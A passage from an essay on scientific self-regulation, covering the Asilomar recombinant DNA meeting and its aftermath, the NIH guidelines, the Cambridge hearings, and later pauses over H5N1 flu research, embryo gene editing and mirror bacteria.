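| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
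| Low | Cloning frog or insect DNA in the safest bacteria available | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted entry, cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Cloning DNA from mammals or tumour viruses in weakened bacteria | Gloves, cabinets for all transfers, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards |
| High | Giving a very virulent bacterium resistance to another useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |
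| Deferred | Cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous organisms | None considered adequate |

Mertz's 1971 plan to clone SV40 genes in *E. coli* shows how the scheme worked. Because SV40 is an animal virus, she would have needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a bacterium and plasmid shown to grow poorly outside it. No such bacterium was ready in February 1975, so she would have had to wait. But if she had first purified a piece of SV40 DNA and shown that it did not make cells cancerous, she could have started at once in a moderate-risk laboratory with an existing plasmid, then moved to a low-risk laboratory once weakened bacteria became available. She would have had to postpone any experiment that involved growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

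For some researchers, the rules that replaced the pause were stricter than the pause itself. In 1974 the Berg committee had asked them only to think carefully before cloning mammalian DNA. Under the Asilomar scheme, they needed both weakened bacteria and a moderate-risk laboratory before they could do it. Watson later said that his own laboratory's experiments were delayed by a couple of years.

### The lawyers and the last morning

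On the third evening three lawyers addressed the meeting. Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband, said that the public was paying for the research and would want a say in it. Alexander Capron told the scientists to expect some regulation. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking to speak, explained that a technician or neighbour who fell ill might sue for negligence, or under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. He added that the secretary of labor might have the final authority over safety in the scientists' laboratories.

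Berg told Grace that some scientists "blanched", and that the session changed the discussion dramatically. People who had thought they could carry on now felt they had to recommend something. Before Dworkin's talk, another lawyer had warned them on the opening day that the government would make the final decision.

The organisers spent most of that night writing a statement, and each scientist received a copy on the last morning. Berg did not want a formal vote. The organisers had decided to present the statement as their own because, one of them later admitted, "we thought we would be voted down". But Brenner pressed the meeting to respond to a single proposition, that the pause was over and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and nearly everyone agreed.

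The scientists argued over details until lunch, when Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its final wording. An observer counted about four hands against. Lederberg, Watson and Cohen were certainly among them, and two others, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, later said that they had voted no. If everybody voted, about 97% were in favour, but there seems to be no count of abstentions. The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for NIH-funded laboratories.

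### Why the pause held

Berg recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that many scientists were dismayed by the moratorium but that everyone observed it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. Nobody enforced the pause, so these claims probably mean only that no violation came to light. But a secret violation would have been of limited use, because scientists get credit by publishing, and nobody could have published a forbidden experiment without revealing that they had done it.

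One laboratory's refusal to pause would also have done less damage than Joliot-Curie's refusal in 1939, which was enough to defeat that year's secrecy plan. Suppose 20 laboratories each plan one experiment with the same small chance of releasing something dangerous. If 19 stop, the total risk falls by about 95%, so a biologist who expected others to cheat still had a good reason to comply.

The small size of the field made it easier to reach everybody, but that can't be enough to explain why the pause held. In the spring of 1939, only teams in Paris and at Columbia were doing the crucial experiments on neutrons from fission, and they still failed to agree. Writers often give the field's size as the reason the pause held, and the astronomer Martin Rees, for example, has suggested that a voluntary agreement was easier at the time of the pause than it would be now.

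NIH funded much of the research, including some in Europe. It did not enforce the 1974 pause, so its funding mattered more later, when it made safety rules a condition of its grants. Still, anyone who openly defied the Berg committee would soon have had to ask a panel of fellow scientists for money.

The pause also had little effect on most scientists' work. It covered only two types of experiment and lasted seven months, with a meeting already planned to review it. Some scientists did make real sacrifices. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped Type 1 experiments that were already under way and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Watson recalled being depressed at Asilomar because he could not tell whether his experiments would be delayed by six months or several years. A pause with no planned review might have lost the support of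 people like him much sooner.

The people asking for the pause were among those with the most to lose from it. Berg thought this was the main reason the public trusted them, and it probably persuaded other scientists too. Szilard had been an unemployed refugee when he asked a Nobel Prize winner to give up credit for a discovery, whereas the eleven signatories of 1974 were some of the best-known molecular biologists in the United States, and several had helped invent the methods they wanted to restrict. Even so, Baltimore had doubted beforehand that such a small group could bring about a moratorium.

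Fear of outside regulation explains the 1975 vote better than it explains why people complied with the pause in 1974. Berg wrote that the scientists at Asilomar had a stake in "not leaving the rules for conducting the research to be set by others". Dworkin made that fear more vivid, but the pause had held for seven months by the time he spoke. Baltimore and Berg both told Grace that the meeting succeeded largely because they kept it to scientific questions. Getting 150 biologists to agree on the ethics of altering human genes would have been much harder.

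Business interests were still weak, although Yi points out that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, midway through the pause, and that Berg knew about the effort. If companies had already been competing to sell products, a seven-month delay would have cost them far more.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* compares six episodes, including Asilomar and Szilard's campaign, and finds that five factors seem to make self-governance more likely: an obvious risk, a threat of government action, a small field, support from respected scientists, and support from gatekeepers such as journals. Six cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. The narrow terms of the 1974 pause and the standing of its signatories look like the most important reasons scientists complied, because Szilard's plan lacked a respected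 sponsor and would have covered the field's most valuable results indefinitely.

### Did the scientists misjudge one another?

The votes of 1973 and 1975 could be read as cases of pluralistic ignorance, in which many people are privately worried but think their colleagues are not, though the evidence for 1973 is thin. Boyer gave his talk, two people raised the hazards the same day, and a large majority voted to act the next morning. Worried scientists may have discovered overnight that they were not alone, but the news was less than a day old, so many may have been hearing the argument for the first time.

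The gap between the two votes in 1973 is more informative. Some people were willing to tell the Academy about the danger but not to publish the letter. They were probably worried mainly about how the public or the government would react. They can't have been too embarrassed to raise the subject with colleagues, since they had just voted to do so.

The best evidence of a misjudgement comes from 1975, when the organisers expected to lose a vote but won it overwhelmingly. They had listened to complaints for three days, and the loudest critics, such as Watson and Lederberg, had few followers. Yet the lawyers had spoken only the night before, so some of the support may have been new. The misjudgement did little harm, because the organisers were prepared to submit their recommendations without the meeting's approval.

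Cohen and Boyer remembered a misjudgement in the opposite direction. In a history that Grace quotes, Cohen complained of an "almost religious fervor" and said that people who disagreed were afraid to say so. If he was right, some people who voted for the statement privately opposed it, and each may have thought that hardly anyone else did. A show of hands in front of Berg and Baltimore could not rule this out. But Cohen was on the losing side, Boyer himself recalled a lot of shouting from the floor, and Anderson, Watson and Lederberg had all objected in public. Cohen also said that he voted against letting the organisers write the final text after the meeting, so his vote does not show that he thought the experiments were safe.

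Another possibility is that the scientists understood one another well but wanted different things. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Suppose a meeting has four equal groups of specialists, each wanting strict rules for everyone but itself. Strict rules for each group would pass by three votes to one, with only that group opposed.

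## What followed Asilomar

In 1976 NIH replaced the interim rules from Asilomar with detailed guidelines, and for a time a city council and several members of Congress wanted stricter controls. Meanwhile, biologists came to believe that most of the danger had never existed, and by 1982 NIH had dropped many of its requirements.

### The 1976 guidelines

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee finished draft guidelines in December 1975. NIH director Donald Fredrickson invited public comment, then issued them in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and gave the rest two ratings, one for the laboratory and one for the organism. The laboratory ratings, P1 to P4, roughly matched Asilomar's four levels of containment. At P4, scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets, as Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant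 DNA Research* (1983).

The biological containment levels were EK1, the standard K-12 strain of *E. coli*, and EK2 and EK3, which were weakened versions. Anyone who developed a weakened strain had to send NIH data on how well it survived. A strain qualified as EK2 only if no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions.

At first the guidelines bound only scientists with NIH funding, who could lose it for breaking them. Other federal agencies soon adopted the guidelines, which extended them to most university research. A company spending its own money could legally ignore them. Grace reports that companies apparently followed them anyway, and more rigorously than most universities, because they had strong incentives and more money for safety. That is hard to check, since companies did not have to report their experiments, and NIH had no formal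 procedure for voluntary compliance until 1980.

A speaker in a debate printed in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976) quoted NIH as saying in its guidelines that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on", but not known without data.

### The Cambridge hearings

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted on recombinant DNA research. Harvard wanted to build a special containment laboratory, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June 1976. According to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room, including him, did not know their abbreviations.

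After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It later extended the halt to about seven months, the same length as the scientists' own pause. The council also asked for a citizens' review board. Some people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research alongside neutral citizens, but the city manager rejected this in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976).

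The board's members included a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a doctor. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions, including that each institution write a manual of its procedures. In February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban and adopted the board's recommendations. *DNA Is Here to Stay*, in The Harvard Crimson, reported that the vote was unanimous because Vellucci also supported the recommendations.

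Scientists at Asilomar had feared what outsiders would do with their field. In Cambridge, seven outsiders studied the evidence for months and reached conclusions close to those of NIH's experts. The city was unusual in having two famous universities that wanted the work to go ahead, so other places might have decided differently. But several that passed their own laws, including Princeton, Berkeley and New York State, also based them on the NIH guidelines.

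Actors restaged the first hearing in the same room in June 2026. GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) credits the original hearing with preparing the way for the city's biotechnology industry. Settled rules may well have reassured companies, though Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted them anyway.

### The federal bills

In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy asked President Ford to find ways to make everyone, including industry, follow the guidelines. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year alone. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), reports that some would have licensed laboratories and others would have stopped all the research until the risk was assessed. Two bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and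 H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber.

Members of Congress disagreed about many of the provisions, including whether federal standards should override local ones. Harvard wanted federal control, largely because of its trouble with Cambridge, as The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* explained. Scientists also lobbied against legislation. Maxine Singer, one of Asilomar's organisers, wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", which she thought would be inflexible.

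Berg told Grace that people lost interest in a ban once they saw that the technique could be profitable. The prospect of profit probably contributed, but the falling estimate of risk fits the dates better. Kennedy withdrew his support for S. 1217 in September 1977, three months after a meeting of experts concluded that K-12 was harmless and a year before anyone made human insulin in bacteria.

### How the estimate of risk fell

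The first evidence concerned K-12 itself. In British tests in 1975, volunteers swallowed the bacteria, which disappeared from their intestines within days. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether a foreign gene could make K-12 dangerous. According to Talbot, they agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a *pathogen*, an organism that causes disease. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium must attach to the intestine, compete with the strains already there, resist the body's defences and spread to other people. K-12 had lost much of this ability during decades in laboratories, and one added gene would not restore it all.

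This did not settle every worry. K-12 might still pass a plasmid to a hardier strain, or make a harmful protein during the few days it survived. Susan Wright's history, *Molecular Politics*, treats the risk assessments of these years as political as well as scientific. That seems right, at least about their timing. The controversy had started with the fear that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes might infect people or give them cancer. NIH published its first proposals to relax the guidelines in September 1977, before anyone had tested this.

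Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin led a group at NIH that ran such a test. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in hamsters. Mice make antibodies to it, so a blood test can reveal even a mild infection. Working in a P4 laboratory, the group spliced the complete DNA of the virus into plasmids and put the plasmids into weakened K-12. They then fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice with polyoma by either route.

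The group also tested whether the virus's DNA could cause infection without any bacteria, because a negative result means little unless the test could have come out positive. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected DNA could infect mice, but was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the intact virus. The typical infective dose was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram, or roughly 20 million to 200 million copies. Mice that ate micrograms of the DNA, at least a thousand times as much, stayed healthy.

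A billion bacteria, each with 20 copies of the viral DNA, carry 20 billion copies, or at least 100 infective doses. A mouse injected with them should fall ill if its cells can get at the DNA and use it. One reason they can't is that viral DNA is a ring, and splicing it into a plasmid cuts the ring open. When the researchers instead joined two copies end to end, which left one complete sequence uninterrupted, the injected DNA infected some mice, though far less readily than the virus did.

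Putting the virus's DNA into bacteria therefore made it much less dangerous than the virus that scientists already handled. The experiments covered only one virus and could not rule out other harms, such as a bacterium that made a toxin. But they were a severe test of the danger that had worried Pollack in 1971.

### Relaxing the rules

The main steps, as Talbot and Johnson record them, were as follows:

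| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and complete exemption for those that seemed safest |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies; many scientists now had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further experiments, and less notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for nearly all work with K-12 |
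| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

The 1978 revision also gave outsiders a larger role. NIH's advisory committee had begun with 14 members, all scientists. It now had 25, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's safety committee had to include two members from outside the university.

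In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. A review panel disagreed, and in February 1982 the committee voted 17–3 to keep them compulsory. The scientists could have abolished their own rules once they thought the danger was small, but they mostly chose not to.

### Was the alarm a mistake?

Grace concluded in 2015 that the dangers the scientists had feared were almost nonexistent. Berg had written in 2004 that biologists had done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented harm to public health. MIRI, which published Grace's report, noted that nobody had independently checked its conclusions, but few biologists would dispute the one about the dangers.

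They do dispute whether people should have known it in 1975. Watson, who had heckled at Asilomar that nobody could measure the risks, came to regard the attempt at self-regulation as a mistake. Berg agreed in 2000 that "we overestimated the risks", but said that caution had been sensible without data. He told Grace that most members of his committee had thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, though none could say the risk was zero.

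Watson's observation about measurement supports Berg's position at least as well as his own, because a risk that nobody can measure may be large. The sceptics had one good argument at the time. The microbiologist Bernard Davis reasoned that a bacterium burdened with foreign genes should lose out to its wild competitors. This made an epidemic unlikely, but it was less reassuring about a laboratory worker who swallowed a fresh culture. Biologists now know that bacteria in nature often take up foreign DNA, so the new combinations were less unnatural than they seemed. Grace notes that nobody knew this then. She found no strong evidence either way and tentatively sided with the majority who had thought the risk worth acting on.

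Grace thinks the precautions would have helped somewhat if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism would escape about once a month, and better procedures halve that rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the procedures halve the number of cases, but if it could destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month.

The weakened bacteria were also hardier than their makers believed. They depended on nutrients that are scarce outside laboratories, but the geneticist George Church and his colleagues later showed that the bacteria could live on the contents of burst wild *E. coli*, which are common in sewers and intestines. If that made survival 10,000 times more likely than the one in 100 million that EK2 allowed, a leak of 10 million bacteria would be expected to leave 1,000 survivors instead of 0.1.

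The clearest benefit was to ordinary laboratory safety, which needed improving regardless of recombinant DNA. Many molecular biologists had come from physics or chemistry with little training in handling germs. Fredrickson recalled that they worked with viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth. The new rules made them learn better habits, and both Berg and Church count this among Asilomar's most important results.

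Grace also thinks the meeting plausibly averted federal regulation. The guidelines did give Congress a reason to leave the matter alone, but without the scientists' public warnings, there might have been no hearings in Cambridge and no bills to defeat. Asilomar may have helped both to start the political fight and to end it. Fredrickson described the years after the meeting as half a decade of recriminations and anxiety.

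### What the meeting left out

Critics object more to the organisers' decision to rule out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetically modified food, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". The biologist Robert Sinsheimer made much the same complaint in 1975.

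The omission of ethics is the easier one to defend. The experiments on the agenda could begin within weeks, but nobody could yet alter a human embryo's genes, so biologists had decades to discuss the ethics of doing so before the delay could do harm.

Biological weapons were a more urgent problem. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its programme. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Soviet scientists later used recombinant DNA to make germs more virulent and more resistant to antibiotics. Giving bacteria new resistance was one of the two kinds of experiment the 1974 letter had asked everybody to postpone.

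The scientists gave the subject some attention. Novick's working group called for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, and Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency after the meeting to ask whether the 1972 treaty covered them. Berg told Grace that they had felt there was little they could usefully say. A longer discussion would hardly have stopped a government that was already breaking a treaty, but it might have made Western officials more suspicious, as they needed to be. As late as June 1982, NIH's advisory committee decided against adding a ban on weapons work to its guidelines, on the grounds that the treaty already prohibited it.

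The public was also missing from Asilomar, apart from the journalists and a few lawyers. The Cambridge board later showed that laypeople could judge the technical questions after hearing 75 hours of testimony. Asilomar's four days were too short for that kind of education, but NIH had time for it in the more than a year it spent on the guidelines. Its advisory committee had no lay members until 1976.

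The last charge is that self-regulation mainly served the scientists. Boyer himself said afterwards that the attempt to avoid government regulation had seemed self-serving to him. Cobb thinks that if Stanford's patent application had become known before or during the meeting, people would have seen self-regulation as a way to get rich quickly.

The scientists plainly wanted to keep control, but they also drew attention to a danger that hardly anyone else had noticed, and most of them would have had less trouble if they had kept quiet. Their motives would have mattered most in a harder case that never arose, in which the experiments looked moderately dangerous but there was no firm evidence. It isn't clear that people whose careers depended on the work would then have stopped it for good, and Grace could not tell either.

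### The Spirit of Asilomar

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for an anniversary conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar". The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy organised it with the Science History Institute and tried to correct some of the 1975 meeting's omissions. They invited social scientists, artists, activists, Indigenous people and many young researchers. Biological weapons were on the agenda this time, along with artificial intelligence in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and the public's role in decisions. The discussion of synthetic cells included "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

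Not everyone thought the organisers had succeeded. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reported a statement that campaign groups issued during the conference. In it, they challenged the conference's democratic legitimacy and said that scientists must not regulate themselves. One young participant wrote that most of those present in effect worked in biotechnology. Participants also barely discussed some of the field's most bitter disputes, such as the editing of human embryos and experiments that make viruses more dangerous, though Cobb says the organisers had wanted to discuss the virus experiments.

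Participants at the conference drafted nearly 30 short statements, called "entreaties", rather than a single agreement, and the organisers published the 27 that won enough support. They covered subjects from banning biological weapons to community-owned laboratories. Two on using biotechnology in conservation, for example to revive extinct species, only set out the arguments on each side.

An entreaty needed only about 30 supporters, a tenth of the participants, so its publication is weak evidence of what the conference as a whole believed. In 1975 the scientists had a single practical question, whether and how to restart their experiments, and nearly all of them had a stake in answering it by the last morning. Nobody in 2025 had stopped work to wait for the conference's conclusions. Adding subjects that critics said the 1975 meeting had left out made the discussion fairer and broader but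 a decision much less likely.

### Judging a precaution when nothing happens

The danger never appeared, but that is weak evidence against the 1974 pause. If people take precautions against 100 separate dangers, each with a 2% chance of being real, about 98 of the precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary. They may still have been worth taking, depending on what people could have known at the time and how much harm the delay did.

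Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm it would do, r the share of that harm the precaution would prevent, and C the precaution's cost. It is worth taking if

p × r × H > C.

Suppose the precaution would cause 500 deaths by delaying useful medicines, but would prevent half of the million deaths an outbreak would otherwise cause. Then it is worth taking if p, the probability of an outbreak, is above 500 / (0.5 × 1,000,000), or 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but in 1974 nobody had enough evidence to be confident that the probability was below a figure like that.

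The pause probably did little harm. It postponed two kinds of experiment for seven months, and scientists could do them afterwards, whereas nobody could have recalled a harmful organism once it had spread. Human insulin, the most famous early product, entered trials in 1980, and diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle in the meantime.

The 1976 guidelines were a heavier burden because they slowed a much wider range of research for years, while new evidence weakened the case for them. After the Falmouth meeting in 1977 and the polyoma results in 1979, strict containment was hard to justify for routine work with *E. coli* K-12. NIH eased the requirements twice, but it took until July 1981 to exempt nearly all of this work.

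## Later pauses in biology: influenza, gene editing and mirror bacteria

Since 2012, biologists have tried to pause or prevent three kinds of work, in a field far larger and richer than it was during the 1974 pause. For a year, influenza researchers stopped experiments that made bird flu more transmissible. Geneticists asked everyone not to create gene-edited babies, but a scientist in China created them anyway. In 2024 a group of biologists asked that nobody build bacteria from mirror-image molecules, which is not yet possible.

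### The influenza pause

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so it spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people. A US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help someone misuse the results.

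On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day halt to any work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), the board's chairman had promoted the idea, modelling it partly on the recombinant DNA pause. Unlike the biologists of 1974, who had raised the alarm themselves, the flu researchers were responding to other people's concerns. In their letter, they referred to a "perceived fear" of an accident and assured the public that the work was safe. Fouchier said it was a pity that things had come to this, and admitted that he and his colleagues were worried the government might step in.

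The advisory board changed its mind in March, and both papers appeared in full by June. Anyone could then read how the teams had altered the virus, while the signatories were still bound by their own agreement not to make more of it. The pause therefore lowered the risk of an accident but not the risk of misuse, which was the danger the board had originally raised.

The sixty-day pause lasted a year. According to Nature News' *Freeze on mutant flu research set to thaw*, a World Health Organization meeting in February agreed that the halt should last until funders and regulators had settled the safety conditions, and led to a publicity campaign about the benefits of the research. On 23 January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) declared the pause over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They argued that several countries had reviewed their rules, and that a virus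 able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway. Scientists in the United States, or with American funding elsewhere, were to wait until the government had decided on its conditions.

Fouchier told reporters that all 40 people who had announced the pause had signed to restart the work, so 40 leading experts seemed to think the benefits outweighed the risks (WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013)). This was weak evidence, because most of them had thought so a year earlier. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits (CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013)). *Nature*'s editors, who had published Kawaoka's paper, also objected to the lack of an independent assessment.

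### From a pause to a ban

In February 2013 the US health department, which includes NIH, set seven conditions for funding such experiments. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, considers the first condition the most important. It required that the new virus be one that could evolve naturally. Studying a virus that could not evolve naturally does little to prepare for a natural outbreak, and such a virus could probably cause an outbreak only by escaping from a laboratory.

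The research stopped again in 2014 because of unrelated accidents. US government laboratories shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the White House suspended funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The preparation account explains this well, because officials already had a definition of the worrying research and critics had been arguing against it for two years.

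The suspension lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals that might create a pandemic virus. Over the next seven years, the department reviewed only four. Two went ahead with changes, one received money only for its less risky parts, and one failed. Epstein compares this with a survey of biosafety staff, in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such viruses. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of this research.

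COVID-19 changed the politics because the pandemic began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, turned the suspension into a ban. The ban covers work that aims to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Borderline proposals go to an independent review body. Scientists who fail to report forbidden results can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-November to issue detailed instructions, and the policy does not yet bind private funders.

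Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against these experiments, welcomed the policy and reads it as prohibiting work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that the ban will weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In August Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that gain-of-function research is necessary for fighting pandemics. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *Headwinds and harm*, replied that they had confused dangerous gain-of-function research with ordinary genetics, and asked for one example of a drug, vaccine or test that the dangerous research had helped to produce. Much of the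 dispute is about which research the ban covers, and the agencies have not yet specified its limits.

### Gene editing and He Jiankui

CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, made gene editing cheap and fairly easy after 2012. Editing embryos raises a special difficulty because the resulting child can pass the changes on to later generations. In March 2015, amid rumours that Chinese researchers had already edited human embryos in the laboratory, Edward Lanphier and four colleagues called in *Nature* for a voluntary halt to such work, even for research. A week later in *Science*, 18 scientists and lawyers, including Paul Berg and David Baltimore from the 1974 committee, strongly discouraged anyone from trying to produce a gene-edited baby but did not ask for a halt to laboratory research.

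That December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. Its organising committee, chaired by Baltimore, said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. The committee did not say who would decide when either condition had been met. In 2017 the US academies were more permissive, concluding in a report that trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight and where parents had no reasonable alternative.

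He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, took that report as support for his existing plans. In November 2018, just before a second summit in Hong Kong, he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but fertility clinics could already prevent him from passing it on, so the editing exposed the girls to an unknown risk for little benefit. The case failed the academies' conditions. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court found that He and his colleagues had forged ethics documents and that a third edited child had been born. It sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

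Chinese guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003 but set no clear punishment, and the scientific consensus had no means of detecting a breach. Several American scientists knew something of He's plans, and some advised him against them. Craig Mello, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018. He told He that he disapproved and would rather not hear more, according to emails that the Associated Press obtained. This looks something like diffusion of responsibility, but nobody had told scientists whom to warn, and a confidant could reasonably have believed that a hospital ethics committee was dealing with it.

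A biologist who broke the 1974 pause could not have claimed credit for the work without admitting the breach. He Jiankui expected such an admission to make him famous, and compared himself with Robert Edwards, the pioneer of in vitro fertilisation, whom many people had condemned before he won a Nobel Prize. Statements that something is "not yet" permitted may encourage this hope, since whoever does it first can expect the rules to allow it later.

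The consensus still had some influence. Scientists condemned He almost unanimously, and by the end of 2025 no one else had credibly announced an edited baby. But China had by then made implanting edited embryos a crime, so it is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from scientists' disapproval and how much from the threat of legal punishment. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists asked governments for a formal global moratorium, and in 2025 three societies for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year one. Meanwhile, an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

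### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things nearly always use only one. Their DNA is right-handed and the amino acids in their proteins are left-handed, as Stanford University's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024) explains. In a *mirror bacterium*, every such molecule would have the opposite form. Its parts would fit one another, so in principle it could live and divide as other bacteria do.

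The molecules of mirror bacteria would fit badly with those of other organisms. An immune system recognises microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and it uses enzymes to break them up. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares the mismatch to putting a left glove on a right hand (Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). John Glass, who helped make the first cell with a synthetic genome, thinks an infection might be like having many immune deficiencies at once. The viruses that attack bacteria and the microbes that eat them also depend on molecules with matching shapes. Without these natural enemies, mirror bacteria might spread through soil and water and infect plants and animals as well as people.

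The mismatch would also handicap the bacterium, which could not digest much of the food that other bacteria live on. But some simple nutrients have no handedness, and the scientists who studied the question concluded that a sufficiently robust strain might survive on the nutrients it could use.

### The warning of December 2024

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) described the danger of mirror bacteria. They argued that nobody should create them without convincing evidence that this would be safe, and that funders should refuse to pay for work with that aim. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, specialists in immunology, ecology and biosecurity, and the genome pioneers Craig Venter and George Church. They also published a 299-page technical report.

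The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the authors had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. Adamala, for example, had worked on one of two projects connected with mirror life that the US National Science Foundation funded in 2019. No accident or public alarm had prompted their change of mind. The shared-signal account explains little about how they came to agree, but it may help to explain why they then published together. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay on the warning, argues that the threat is avoidable only if people have "common knowledge" of it. A biologist who read the 38-author warning in *Science* learned the argument and also that prominent colleagues had publicly endorsed it.

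The Sloan Foundation, which funds scientific research, has said it will not support attempts to create mirror organisms, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*. A new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, began working with institutions on how to prevent their creation. Participants at the Asilomar anniversary conference discussed the subject in February 2025, and meetings in Paris and Manchester followed. According to *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), on the Kazakh news site kz24.news, the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of a possible catastrophe, the research institute RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone in the world from creating mirror life, and specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September.

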